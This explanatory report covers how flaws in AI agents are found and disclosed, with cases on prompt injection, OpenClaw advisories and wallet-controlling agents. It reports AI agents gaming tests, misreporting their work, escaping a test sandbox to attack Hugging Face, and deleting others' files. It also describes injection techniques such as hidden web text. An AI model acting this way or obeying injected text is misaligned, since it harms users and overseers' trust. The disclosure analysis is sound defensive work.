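# Who finds flaws in AI agents and how the findings reach the public

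## What is a flaw in an AI agent, and how is one normally reported?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a command shell or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can book a table, edit a file or send a message. Agents also read many web pages, emails and shared documents that their owners did not write, so a flaw in an agent can let a stranger direct its actions. Independent researchers, security firms, universities, governments and the companies that make agents look for such flaws. Their findings reach the public through customs and institutions that the software world developed over nearly four decades, mostly for simpler defects.

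### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The developer supplies standing instructions (what the agent is for, what it must not do) and the user adds a request. Tools are ordinary software that the model can call. When the model writes a call in an agreed format, the surrounding code carries it out, for example by running a search or opening a file, and adds the result to the model's input. Permissions determine what the agent may do with the tools, such as whether it can only read a calendar or also change it, and whether it must ask first. Anything the tools bring back from elsewhere is outside data.

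Suppose Ana asks her assistant to look up a museum's Sunday opening hours and put a visit in her calendar. The developer's code combines the standing instructions, Ana's request and a list of the available tools into one text. The model produces a call to the browser, and the code fetches the museum's page and appends its contents to the text. Somebody has added a sentence to that page, in white letters on a white background, asking any AI assistant to include a reminder about a yellow umbrella. Ana would never see the sentence, but the model receives it along with everything else. The model's next output is a call to the calendar tool to add a museum visit on Sunday at ten o'clock, with a reminder to bring a yellow umbrella. The assistant has permission to write to the calendar, so the code saves the entry.

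The browser fetched the right page and the calendar stored what it received, so nothing broke in the usual sense, but a stranger still wrote in Ana's calendar. The umbrella entry is harmless because the stranger wanted nothing worse and the assistant could do little else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker could therefore do much more harm through an assistant that can also send mail.

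### Three kinds of flaw

Some flaws in agents are ordinary software bugs. For example, an agent's calendar tool might not check whose calendar it is changing, so a request with another customer's account number would change that customer's calendar. The language model has little to do with this bug. A programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and release a new version.

Ana's umbrella is a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C explains that developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation,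 because it processes everything as a single run of text and predicts what follows. Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. Each of these makes an attack less likely to succeed, but attackers can keep rewording their requests, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

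He recommends limiting the damage instead. One rule he finds attractive is that an agent reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, this rule would have kept the umbrella out of Ana's calendar, because the museum has no right to write there. But it would also have stopped the assistant from adding the visit without asking Ana first, and avoiding such interruptions is much of the reason for having an agent.

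Other flaws involve no attacker. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test and reports success. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common AI reporting form, defines "flaw" broadly enough to include such cases, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition applies with or without malice and whether or not harm has followed. The proposal uses "incident" only for an event that has already done harm or broken a policy.

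One report can involve more than one kind of flaw. If Ana's assistant also had the account-number bug, a hidden sentence on the museum's page might cause it to access other customers' calendars. The vendor (the company or project that makes the agent or the affected component) could fix the bug in an afternoon, but the hidden sentence would still work on Ana's own calendar.

### How the reporting system came about

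Security people spent much of the 1990s arguing about whom to tell when they found a flaw. One camp wanted to tell only the vendor, arguing that publication helped attackers. The other practised full disclosure, publishing the details at once, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993. Supporters of full disclosure argued that vendors fixed little until somebody embarrassed them, and that users deserved to know about flaws in the software they ran.

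Coordinating centres pass reports between finders and vendors. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. Coordinated disclosure grew up around such centres. In this practice, the finder first reports a flaw privately, then publishes it at a time agreed with, or at least announced to, the vendor. The agreed silence before publication is called an embargo. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, reduces the process to two questions. Anyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

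Companies began paying outsiders for reports through bug bounties, programmes that reward reports meeting their published rules. Netscape ran an early one in 1995, and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd later managed them for other companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) cites earlier research which found that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a vendor would spend on finding the same bugs itself. Bounties also give finders a reason to accept the vendor's terms.

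Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor still largely controlled the timing. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade, and Project Zero (2019), the Google team that hunts for serious bugs in widely used products, recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore decided to publish the details of each bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. It cited evidence that attackers regularly find the same bugs as defenders, so a slow fix leaves users at risk even when nobody publishes the bug. Project Zero also reckoned that publishing a handful of unfixed bugs helps attackers little, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of further work.

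By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had reported 2,131 bugs under its ninety-day deadline and published only 95 of them without a patch. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. A student without Google's name behind them may not get the same attention by setting the same deadline. Ninety days became a common default, but Project Zero now plans to shorten its deadline to thirty days by January 2028 because AI has sped up attackers (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*).

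### The path of a report

Ana, puzzled by the umbrella, shows the entry to Ben, a friend who studies computer security. Ben finds the white text, builds a test page and gets the same result with his own assistant. He is now a finder, and for the moment he decides what to do with the finding. He may drop the matter, which CERT/CC considers acceptable.

If Ben goes on, he looks for the vendor's reporting channel. Many vendors publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and how to report it. Some add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over testing that follows the rules. But Piao and colleagues found no channel at 96 (36%) of the 264 companies they examined, all of which had substantial AI products. If the vendor has no channel, Ben can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Either way, he chooses who receives the report, and he and the vendor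 agree on the embargo, unless he has already accepted a bounty programme's conditions. In July 2026, American, Japanese and Dutch agencies advised vendors against blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

The vendor, or a contractor working for it, then triages the report, which means making a first check of whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. Ben sees only the answer, which may be that the behaviour is a design choice. Project Zero publishes its reports when a vendor declines to fix the reported behaviour, reasoning that a vendor who sees no security bug has no grounds for secrecy. It found that vendors' triage improved as a result. Finders who depend on a bounty are less free to publish.

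The vendor also makes the fix, though CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* makes the person who reported the flaw responsible for confirming that the fix works. If the assistant runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can repair it for every customer without their doing anything. Customers who run it on their own machines each have to install the new version, and the vendor doesn't control whether they do.

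Around this time the flaw may get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public catalogue number that security teams and their scanning software use to track it. Numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many vendors are authorities for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority with the best claim to the product, often the vendor itself, has the first opportunity to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide. If the vendor is not an authority and will not request a number, or cannot be reached, the finder can apply to MITRE, the non-profit that acts as the programme's secretariat and as an authority of last resort.

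The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Its formula considers properties such as whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim must do something first, and how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Finders, vendors and numbering authorities can all calculate a score, and their scores can differ. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also provided scores, aiming to add details such as severity to every CVE entry in its National Vulnerability Database. In April 2026, NIST gave up that aim and now does this only for entries that meet set criteria. It had processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 (The Record, 2026) but still could not keep up with submissions. More vulnerabilities will probably now have only the vendor's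 score.

The vendor then publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy in the vendor's own words. Authorities and coordinators sometimes issue their own advisories. A vendor that is also a numbering authority must keep its advisories on a page that anyone can read without logging in. Once the embargo ends, Ben can publish his own account and choose how much technical detail to include and how alarming to make the title.

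News sites, newsletters, databases, social media accounts and chatbots then pass the finding on, usually in fewer words, and nobody controls how they retell it. Even the official entry can omit who found the flaw. The CVE Program bars credit to people or companies from an entry's prose description and leaves it to an optional field, so Ben's name can be lost the first time the finding is copied.

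### Where agent flaws do not fit

Under the CVE Program's written rules, a flaw in an AI agent can qualify as a vulnerability. The program's definition includes behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy, and its rules forbid the authorities that assign CVE numbers from granting or refusing one solely because a product uses AI. Piao and colleagues describe a school of thought that considers a command that leaks private data a vulnerability, whether it went through a database or a language model.

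The entry is harder to fill in for the umbrella sentence than for the account-number bug. According to the security company Zafran, traditional classification calls for a defect with a clear root cause, steps that reproduce it, affected versions and a vendor responsible for the fix. The account-number bug has all of these. The umbrella sentence may work one day and fail the next, because a model can produce different outputs from the same text. Its cause lies partly in the model, partly in the loose permission and partly in the decision to let the assistant read the open web.

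It can also be hard to decide how many CVE numbers to assign. The CVE Program calls for separate numbers for flaws that a vendor could fix independently. If Ben translates the hidden sentence into French and it works again, he has presumably found nothing new. If it also works on a rival's assistant, the answer is less obvious. When a product has a flaw because it uses another product, the count depends on whether there is a secure way to use that other product. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. On a strict reading of David C's argument, that single number would describe a property of language models in general, and no security team could act on it. However, authorities are instructed to assign separate numbers when in doubt, which is more useful.

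Suppose the vendor responds with a filter that blocks Ben's sentence, and Ben gets past it the next day. Under the rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Ben's second report may therefore get no number, even though Ana is no safer than before.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay of April 2025, therefore proposes that researchers share successful injections openly and at once, as they share samples of malware, and keep private reporting for mistakes in an agent's architecture. It argues that calling one blocked prompt "fixed" only gives users a false sense of safety. That seems right when the vendor can block only particular wordings. The argument is weaker when the vendor could block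 the attack however it is worded, for instance by making the assistant ask Ana before it saves anything it composed after reading a web page. An embargo would then protect people while the vendor made the change. But when Ben decides whether to publish, he often cannot tell which situation he is in.

Sometimes there is nobody to report a flaw to. CERT/CC had this problem with an older weakness in image classifiers and similar systems, which give wrong answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to an input. The weakness affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a model in small steps. The method's inventors had not deployed any systems, and no one could list the products that used it.

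An agent that cheats on a task fits this reporting process even less well. The CVE Program's rules advise against counting behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability, and deleting a test usually has none. CVSS starts from an attacker's access, and here there is no attacker. An embargo doesn't do much good either, since its purpose is to keep a flaw from people who would exploit it. The vendor can train the model to cheat less often, but an advisory that lists affected and repaired versions has no way to record a partial improvement.

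Anyone who wants to report such behaviour therefore has to find another way to do it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and that their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients do not pass reports on to other developers by default, so a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to write to each company separately. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the channels existed, and many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, simply appear on social media.

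## Who looks for these flaws?

Ben came across the hidden sentence on the museum's page because a friend showed him an odd calendar entry. Most people who find flaws in agents are looking for them. Which agents they examine, and how closely, depends on who pays them and how much of the product they can see.

### The finders and who pays them

Independent researchers can test anything they can download or open an account for. They live on bug bounties, consulting or an unrelated job. Johann Rehberger, one of the best known, published flaws in AI agents and coding assistants almost daily in August 2025, and Aonan Guan has done similar work on coding agents. Independent researchers don't need an employer's approval to publish, but they pay for their own model usage and, if a vendor objects, their own lawyer.

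Contests attract people who might never write up a finding on their own. Gray Swan, a security startup, pays prizes to participants who get a model to break its rules. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 models in a contest whose results appeared in March 2026, and every model failed against at least one. But most contestants find nothing. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's public collection of test results, lists 4,508 participants alongside its latest contest, and 1,179 of them got at least one attack through.

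Zenity, Oasis Security, depthfirst and Adversa sell tools or testing to companies that build or use agents. Their researchers are salaried, so one person can spend weeks on a single product. Each finding they publish also advertises the company. In February 2026, for example, Oasis reported that a malicious website could take over OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Cryptocurrency-security firms such as SlowMist also look for flaws, because some agents can access their owners' wallets.

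Tenable, a much larger company, sells vulnerability scanners. In November 2025 it described seven weaknesses in ChatGPT. Microsoft sells both security software and agents, so its researchers may examine rivals' products as well as Microsoft's own. Both companies have software on many business computers, which helps them see what their customers run.

University groups are funded by grants and can spend months on one question. This makes them well suited to collecting hundreds of other people's findings and working out what the flaws have in common, which firms have less reason to do. The two most detailed counts of OpenClaw's flaws come from Texas A&M University and the University at Buffalo.

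Taxpayers fund the government testers. In March 2026 CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, warned that OpenClaw's default settings were weak. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published new attacks that hijacked a test agent 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. Britain's AI Security Institute can test versions of models that the public never gets. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its staff had three OpenAI models try to break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted way in. The staff first disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

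A developer's own team sees the most, including source code, logs and unreleased models. Developers publish some of what they find and decide what to leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 17 November, has sections on the models' cyber capabilities and on their use inside the company. Most public safety data comes from developers in this way, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

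Sometimes the victim of an attack finds the flaw. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. According to Faisal, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

Ordinary users also find flaws, without being paid. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin gathered more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums related to OpenClaw. Two language models narrowed these to 1,218 that might concern security, and human readers kept 162. The researchers also reviewed 358 security-tagged issues on GitHub, the site that hosts OpenClaw's code, and found that only 180 described a concrete concern.

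Users see how people actually set up the agent. One Reddit post described a control interface open to outsiders, a disabled sandbox (the sealed-off area where tools are supposed to run), passwords in plain text and too little logging. Testing a fresh installation with sensible settings would not reveal that combination. But Akhond and colleagues did not check whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses, and they present the posts as reports of concerns, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

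### Counting the flaws in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a good case for measuring this search for flaws because its code and security advisories are public. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. Within weeks, more than 100,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is roughly equivalent to bookmarking a project and expressing approval of it.

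In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted the 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the program at fault and compared them with an earlier set of 190 from February. The earlier set is probably a snapshot from the second half of February rather than the initial audit they call it, because by their own dates the total rose from 73 on 16 February to 223 at the end of the month.

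| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | February | 15 April |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who is calling | 40 | 121 |
| Channel adapters | Take in messages from Telegram, Slack and other services | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 40 | 69 |
| Container | Confines tools to a sandbox | 17 | 39 |
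| Plugins and skills | Add abilities, often from third parties | 7 | 28 |
| Model's context | Holds everything the model reads in a session | 5 | 11 |
| Other parts | | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 190 | 470 |

Prompt injection belongs mostly in the row for the model's context, which has 11 of the 470 advisories. The gateway and the channel adapters account for more than half. Most of the flaws people reported in OpenClaw were therefore closer to the account-number bug than to Ana's umbrella, in that a check was missing or tested the wrong thing. These counts don't show that prompt injection is rare, because many injections fit poorly into an advisory.

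A single mistake can also produce many advisories. OpenClaw lets its owner list the people whose messages it should obey. Several channel adapters checked this list against a sender's display name, which anyone can change, instead of the permanent account number. A stranger who renamed himself "alice" could therefore give orders to an agent that trusted Alice. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 advisories to this mistake. Developers had written each adapter separately, so each needed its own fix. They had written the Telegram adapter's tests to pass when it accepted a username, and the fix reversed the expected result.

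The Buffalo group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*) wanted faulty code to test scanning software on, so they downloaded all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published on GitHub between 31 January and 15 May. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because the affected files contained no code that their scanners could read, which left 446.

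The largest category among these, with 77 advisories, was authorization bypass, in which someone does something they have no permission to do. Path traversal (31), in which a crafted file name reaches outside the folder it should stay in, and command injection (30) followed. OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers rated 12 of the 446 as critical, 134 as high, 250 as medium and 50 as low. The two groups sorted the flaws differently, but both found problems mainly in the code that controls permissions.

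Their figures don't show whether the typical OpenClaw flaw was found by a security firm, a student or a machine. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the first 73 advisories as a coordinated audit, and link the later growth to a wider community of researchers and a more mature disclosure process. Zhang and colleagues recorded each flaw's code, type, severity and date, but not who reported it.

The total for OpenClaw also depends on which list is used. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, cites public trackers that listed at least 100 advisories and at least ten CVE identifiers within five months of OpenClaw becoming famous, and notes that vendors' summaries gave larger numbers. GitHub's own list had 602 advisories by mid-May.

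### More searching or worse code?

A rise in OpenClaw security advisories from 190 to 602 in about three months looks like a sign that the program is getting worse. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), from the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, an arm of the Chinese security company 360, takes roughly this view. It blames the growth on developers who put new features ahead of security, and describes a clear acceleration from occasional advisories to more than four a day.

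OpenClaw's total number of advisories kept rising after February, but the daily rate fell by more than half from its peak. By Suwansathit and colleagues' dates, OpenClaw gained about four advisories a day in the first half of February, twelve or thirteen a day in the second half, and five a day from March to mid-April. If their count is comparable with Zhang and colleagues', the rate over the following month was between four and five. A burst of auditing followed by a burst of publication would explain the spike better than a change in the code, because code rarely becomes three times worse for two weeks and then recovers.

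OpenClaw also became famous before it had a mature process for handling reports, so there were still many old flaws for people to find. Its maintainers then published the flaws they fixed. A project that fixed the same flaws without announcing them would have had far fewer on public record.

360's complaint still has some merit. OpenClaw's developers have said that they relied heavily on AI-written code, which, in 360's view, tends to get a feature working without securing it. The repeated mistake over display names also points to a weakness in how the project was built, since one shared check would have prevented all thirteen advisories. New features add new places for flaws, however many people are looking for them.

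To separate these causes, someone would have to find out when each flaw entered the code. If most were months old, the rise would mainly reflect more searching, but if most came in with recent versions, the code would be getting worse. The advisory totals don't show when flaws were introduced, and they are even less useful for comparing products, because a rival with no advisories may be well made or may not have been checked.

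### Automated finders

Some of the searching is now automated. 360 built an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities and ran it on OpenClaw and ten related products. Some of these contain OpenClaw, while others are independent programs with a similar design. In May 2026, 360 reported 23 flaws and rated two critical, ten high and eleven medium. Four were in OpenClaw and seven in Nanobot, a rival agent. 360 listed only one of the 23 flaws as prompt injection.

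According to 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, the agent first works out how a program is built and where an attacker might get in, then examines the weak points. It compares a product's components with a database of known vulnerabilities, which can reveal old flaws left unrepaired in a copy of OpenClaw. It also follows data from file to file to look for new flaws. For example, it found that OpenClaw checked whether a script had the approval it needed to run, but not whether somebody had changed the script since it was approved.

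360 calls this process fully automated. It says it confirmed the 23 flaws through "systematic analysis", but doesn't explain what its staff checked or how many false alarms they rejected. Those omissions matter because a machine can flag possible flaws much faster than people can check them.

Zhang and colleagues give the missing kind of figure for a simpler type of tool. Two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, detected 22% and 14% of 217 OpenClaw flaws. After the researchers added rules written for agents, the scanners detected 67% and 75%. This was by a generous standard that counted an alert anywhere in a file later changed by the fix as a detection. The researchers then ran their rules on all of OpenClaw's current code and got more than 7,000 alerts. They checked 50 by hand, and 44 were false. The other six matched the pattern of a known kind of flaw, but nobody had shown that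 an attacker could use them. At ten minutes an alert, one person would need about thirty working weeks to check them all.

These scanners follow fixed rules, while 360's agent can reason about what it reads, so the 44 out of 50 figure is weak evidence of the agent's error rate. The false alarms do show why somebody has to confirm, after an alert, that an outsider can control the input and that no other part of the program already blocks the attack. In many of them, the suspicious value came from the owner or the program itself, or a safety check was in another file.

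The attack must also work in a setup that people really use. One of the products 360 examined limits how often a visitor may guess its six-digit pairing code, and 360 found a way around the limit. Web browsers block this workaround, so the flaw mainly threatens people who have put the assistant directly on the public internet. A report that left this out would make the danger look much wider than it is.

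Automated tools sometimes can't identify a flaw from the code alone. If a list of forbidden commands lacks an entry, for example, whether the entry belongs there depends on what the developers meant to forbid. Even with their own rules, Zhang and colleagues detected at most half of such flaws. A finder who doesn't check what the developers intended leaves that work to the maintainers, who then have to sort the real reports from the rest.

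### Misbehaviour without an attacker

To discover that an agent deletes failing tests, someone has to give it a task and watch, because searching its code for missing permission checks won't reveal this. Gray Swan tests 20 models this way in a tracker it launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8%.

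By Faisal's account, "cheating" here covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Many people would call that reckless rather than dishonest, so the 62.8% figure does not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash fakes its results most of the time.

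The exact ranking is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could belong above or below models with similar scores. The gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be due to sampling alone, but it could still change with other tasks, since 25 scenarios are a small selection of what people ask agents to do.

A few words in the instructions can determine whether an agent cheats. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its "ability to play chess" against a strong chess program. In all 20 games, Astra used a chess engine it found on the computer and never mentioned this in its final answer. After Hoang added a definition that a test of one's own ability means relying on one's own mind, Astra did not use the engine in any of the next five games.

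Hoang argues that the original instruction was ambiguous, because a model trained to use tools might well count them among its abilities. That is a fair objection to calling every such case cheating. The model's failure to report using the engine is harder to excuse, since a player who thought the engine was allowed would have had no reason to leave it out. Whether or not this was cheating, the result is useful to the vendor because the model complied when the instruction was clearer, at least in five games.

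Testers also need a reliable way to spot cheating. They usually read the records themselves or ask another language model to judge, but Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both methods make mistakes. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This approach can miss cheating that doesn't use a planted shortcut.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cyber tasks, and most of them would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This result could describe behaviour similar to a score of 0.8%, although it sounds much worse, because a model that cheats once in 125 runs will be counted as cheating if the testers run it often enough. The institute also looks for agents that exceed their authority. In August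 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agents took unauthorised actions in tests, including an attempt that involved tricking a human into running malicious code.

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from user complaints. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a searchable collection of 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model sorted the incidents and rated 121 as severe and 1,468 as negligible, but nobody verified the users' accounts. The collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well, but it can suggest which kinds of misbehaviour to test for. For example, 622 incidents involved destructive actions such as deleting things, but only 45 involved tampering with tests.

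Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, and is working with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker, on 12 more benchmarks. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot inflate their scores by training models on them, but this means outsiders largely have to trust that the questions are good.

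### What goes untested

Zhang and colleagues could audit OpenClaw because anyone can download its code. An agent that a bank has set up for its own staff may read customers' letters and approve refunds, but an independent researcher can't download it or sign up to use it. The bank can test it, if its contract with the vendor allows that, but doesn't have to tell anyone the result. Tests of the vendor's standard version may not show how the bank's agent behaves, because each customer picks its own tools and permissions, and often its own model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) gives a small example of how the model can matter. Of its 205 test cases, 15 were attempts to get data out of the machine. OpenClaw carried out none of these with one model and three with another.

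Money also influences which products independent researchers examine. Someone who lives on bounties has little reason to spend a month on a product that offers none, and Piao and colleagues found that many AI companies have no channel for reporting flaws. Small products built on OpenClaw need to be examined separately, because finding a flaw in OpenClaw does not necessarily protect their users. 360 found that the latest version of one such product, sold to businesses, still contained an OpenClaw flaw that others had already reported.

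Language and geography leave other gaps. Akhond and colleagues searched Reddit, and the collection of 3,607 incidents draws on GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. People write mostly in English on all of these sites, so a user who complains in Vietnamese on a local forum will probably appear in neither study. A tester who reads only English may also miss a hidden instruction in another language, or not notice that a filter blocks an instruction in English but allows its translation. 360 examined products that few Western researchers had looked at, and submitted its findings to two Chinese vulnerability databases. Its published list identifies the flaws by their Chinese database numbers, so a security team that follows only CVE identifiers would miss them. An agent sold in one small country, with closed code and no bounty, could have the same faulty permission checks as OpenClaw but no advisories.

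## Why do cryptocurrency-security firms report on AI agents?

Ana could delete the umbrella entry from her calendar. If her assistant had also controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, a hidden sentence on a web page might have cost her money she could never get back. Some people do give agents control of their wallets, so firms known for checking blockchains now check agents too.

### Agents with wallets

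Cryptocurrency transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Whoever has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can sign transfers out of the wallet. Once the network accepts a transfer, usually no bank or court can undo it. If an AI agent can use the key, anyone who can steer the agent can spend the money.

SlowMist (2026) sells security audits to cryptocurrency exchanges, wallet makers and blockchain projects. It also monitors them for attacks, helps them after a theft and traces stolen funds. Agents became part of this business when exchanges began connecting them to customers' accounts. By March 2026, the exchanges Binance and OKX had launched add-ons for agents, and a third, Bitget, offered its own agent, according to a report SlowMist (2026) wrote with Bitget.

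The report mentions a case from a SlowMist audit in which malicious text reached an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The agent then used its wallet tool to transfer funds. Bitget's part of the report adds that thieves with an API key, a password that lets software use an account, can sometimes drain the account without permission to withdraw money. They do this through trades, for instance by making the account overpay for a token they are selling.

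Thieves had already stolen from wallets connected to chat software. In September 2024, users of Banana Gun, a trading bot on the messaging service Telegram, lost about $3 million, according to Rekt's *Frankenclaw* (2026). The theft is good evidence that such wallets attract criminals. But the attackers exploited a flaw in how the bot received messages and did not have to fool a language model, so the case is poor evidence about prompt injection.

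### SlowMist's warning about Clawdbot

On 27 January 2026, SlowMist warned on X that exposed gateways in Clawdbot, later renamed OpenClaw, put hundreds of API keys and private chat logs at risk. Strangers could reach several installations without logging in, and flaws in the code might let them steal passwords or run commands. SlowMist urged owners to restrict which internet addresses could connect.

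The exposure was already public. Jamieson O'Reilly, whom Krebs on Security (2026) describes as a professional penetration tester and founder of the security firm DVULN, had looked for Clawdbot's control page in a search engine for internet-connected devices and found hundreds of copies within seconds. Clawdbot's gateway trusted any connection that seemed to come from the same computer. Many owners had put it behind a badly configured reverse proxy (a server that receives outside traffic and passes it on), which made strangers' connections look local, so the gateway let them in. O'Reilly could read complete chat histories, send messages as the owner and run commands.

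Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* dates O'Reilly's discovery of the exposure to 23 January and other coverage dates it to the 25th, but both dates are before SlowMist's alert. MITRE's case record, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, also credits O'Reilly and lists no CVE identifier for the exposure.

It is unclear whether SlowMist checked any servers itself. It gave no method or scan results with its alert, and the wording is close to that of a slightly earlier news item, Cyber Security News' *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* (2026). That article reported "unauthenticated instances exposed online" and "multiple code flaws" leading to credential theft and remote code execution, and SlowMist made the same points in the same order. Both may have drawn on O'Reilly's own posts, so the similarity doesn't prove copying,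 but SlowMist was probably mostly passing on someone else's finding.

O'Reilly published the research in long posts on X. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly says that Clawdbot's creator, Peter Steinberger, "immediately engaged, started pushing fixes", and that O'Reilly contributed some fixes too. The article doesn't say whether Steinberger heard about the problem before the public did. Coverage of SlowMist's alert doesn't mention a private report either.

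By the time SlowMist posted, an embargo would have protected very little. Owners could also secure their servers without waiting for a new version, and nobody had a list of owners to notify privately. The case for private notice is stronger for O'Reilly's first post, because Steinberger could have used a few days' warning to make the gateway trust fewer connections.

The cryptocurrency press picked up the alert within hours, often making it sound worse or better established. ForkLog's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Clawdbot AI Agent for Cryptocurrency Theft* (2026) reports no stolen cryptocurrency. Its section "Theft of Private Keys" describes how Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of Archestra AI, used a malicious email to get a key out of a machine running Clawdbot. Kukuy then promoted Archestra's own security product. The key was for logging in to other computers, but readers of a cryptocurrency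 site would probably take "private key" to mean the secret that controls a wallet.

BitDegree's *SlowMist Flags Major Security Risk in Clawdbot AI Assistant* says SlowMist "confirmed" the exposure, which suggests an independent check, but SlowMist had not published one. BitDegree and ForkLog both mention O'Reilly, but a later guide from Tenable credits the discovery to "SlowMist and other firms".

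### The ElizaOS experiment

SlowMist's alert was about passwords and chats. The year before, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation had tested the risk to money more directly in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025). They studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with ElizaOS together managed more than $25 million.

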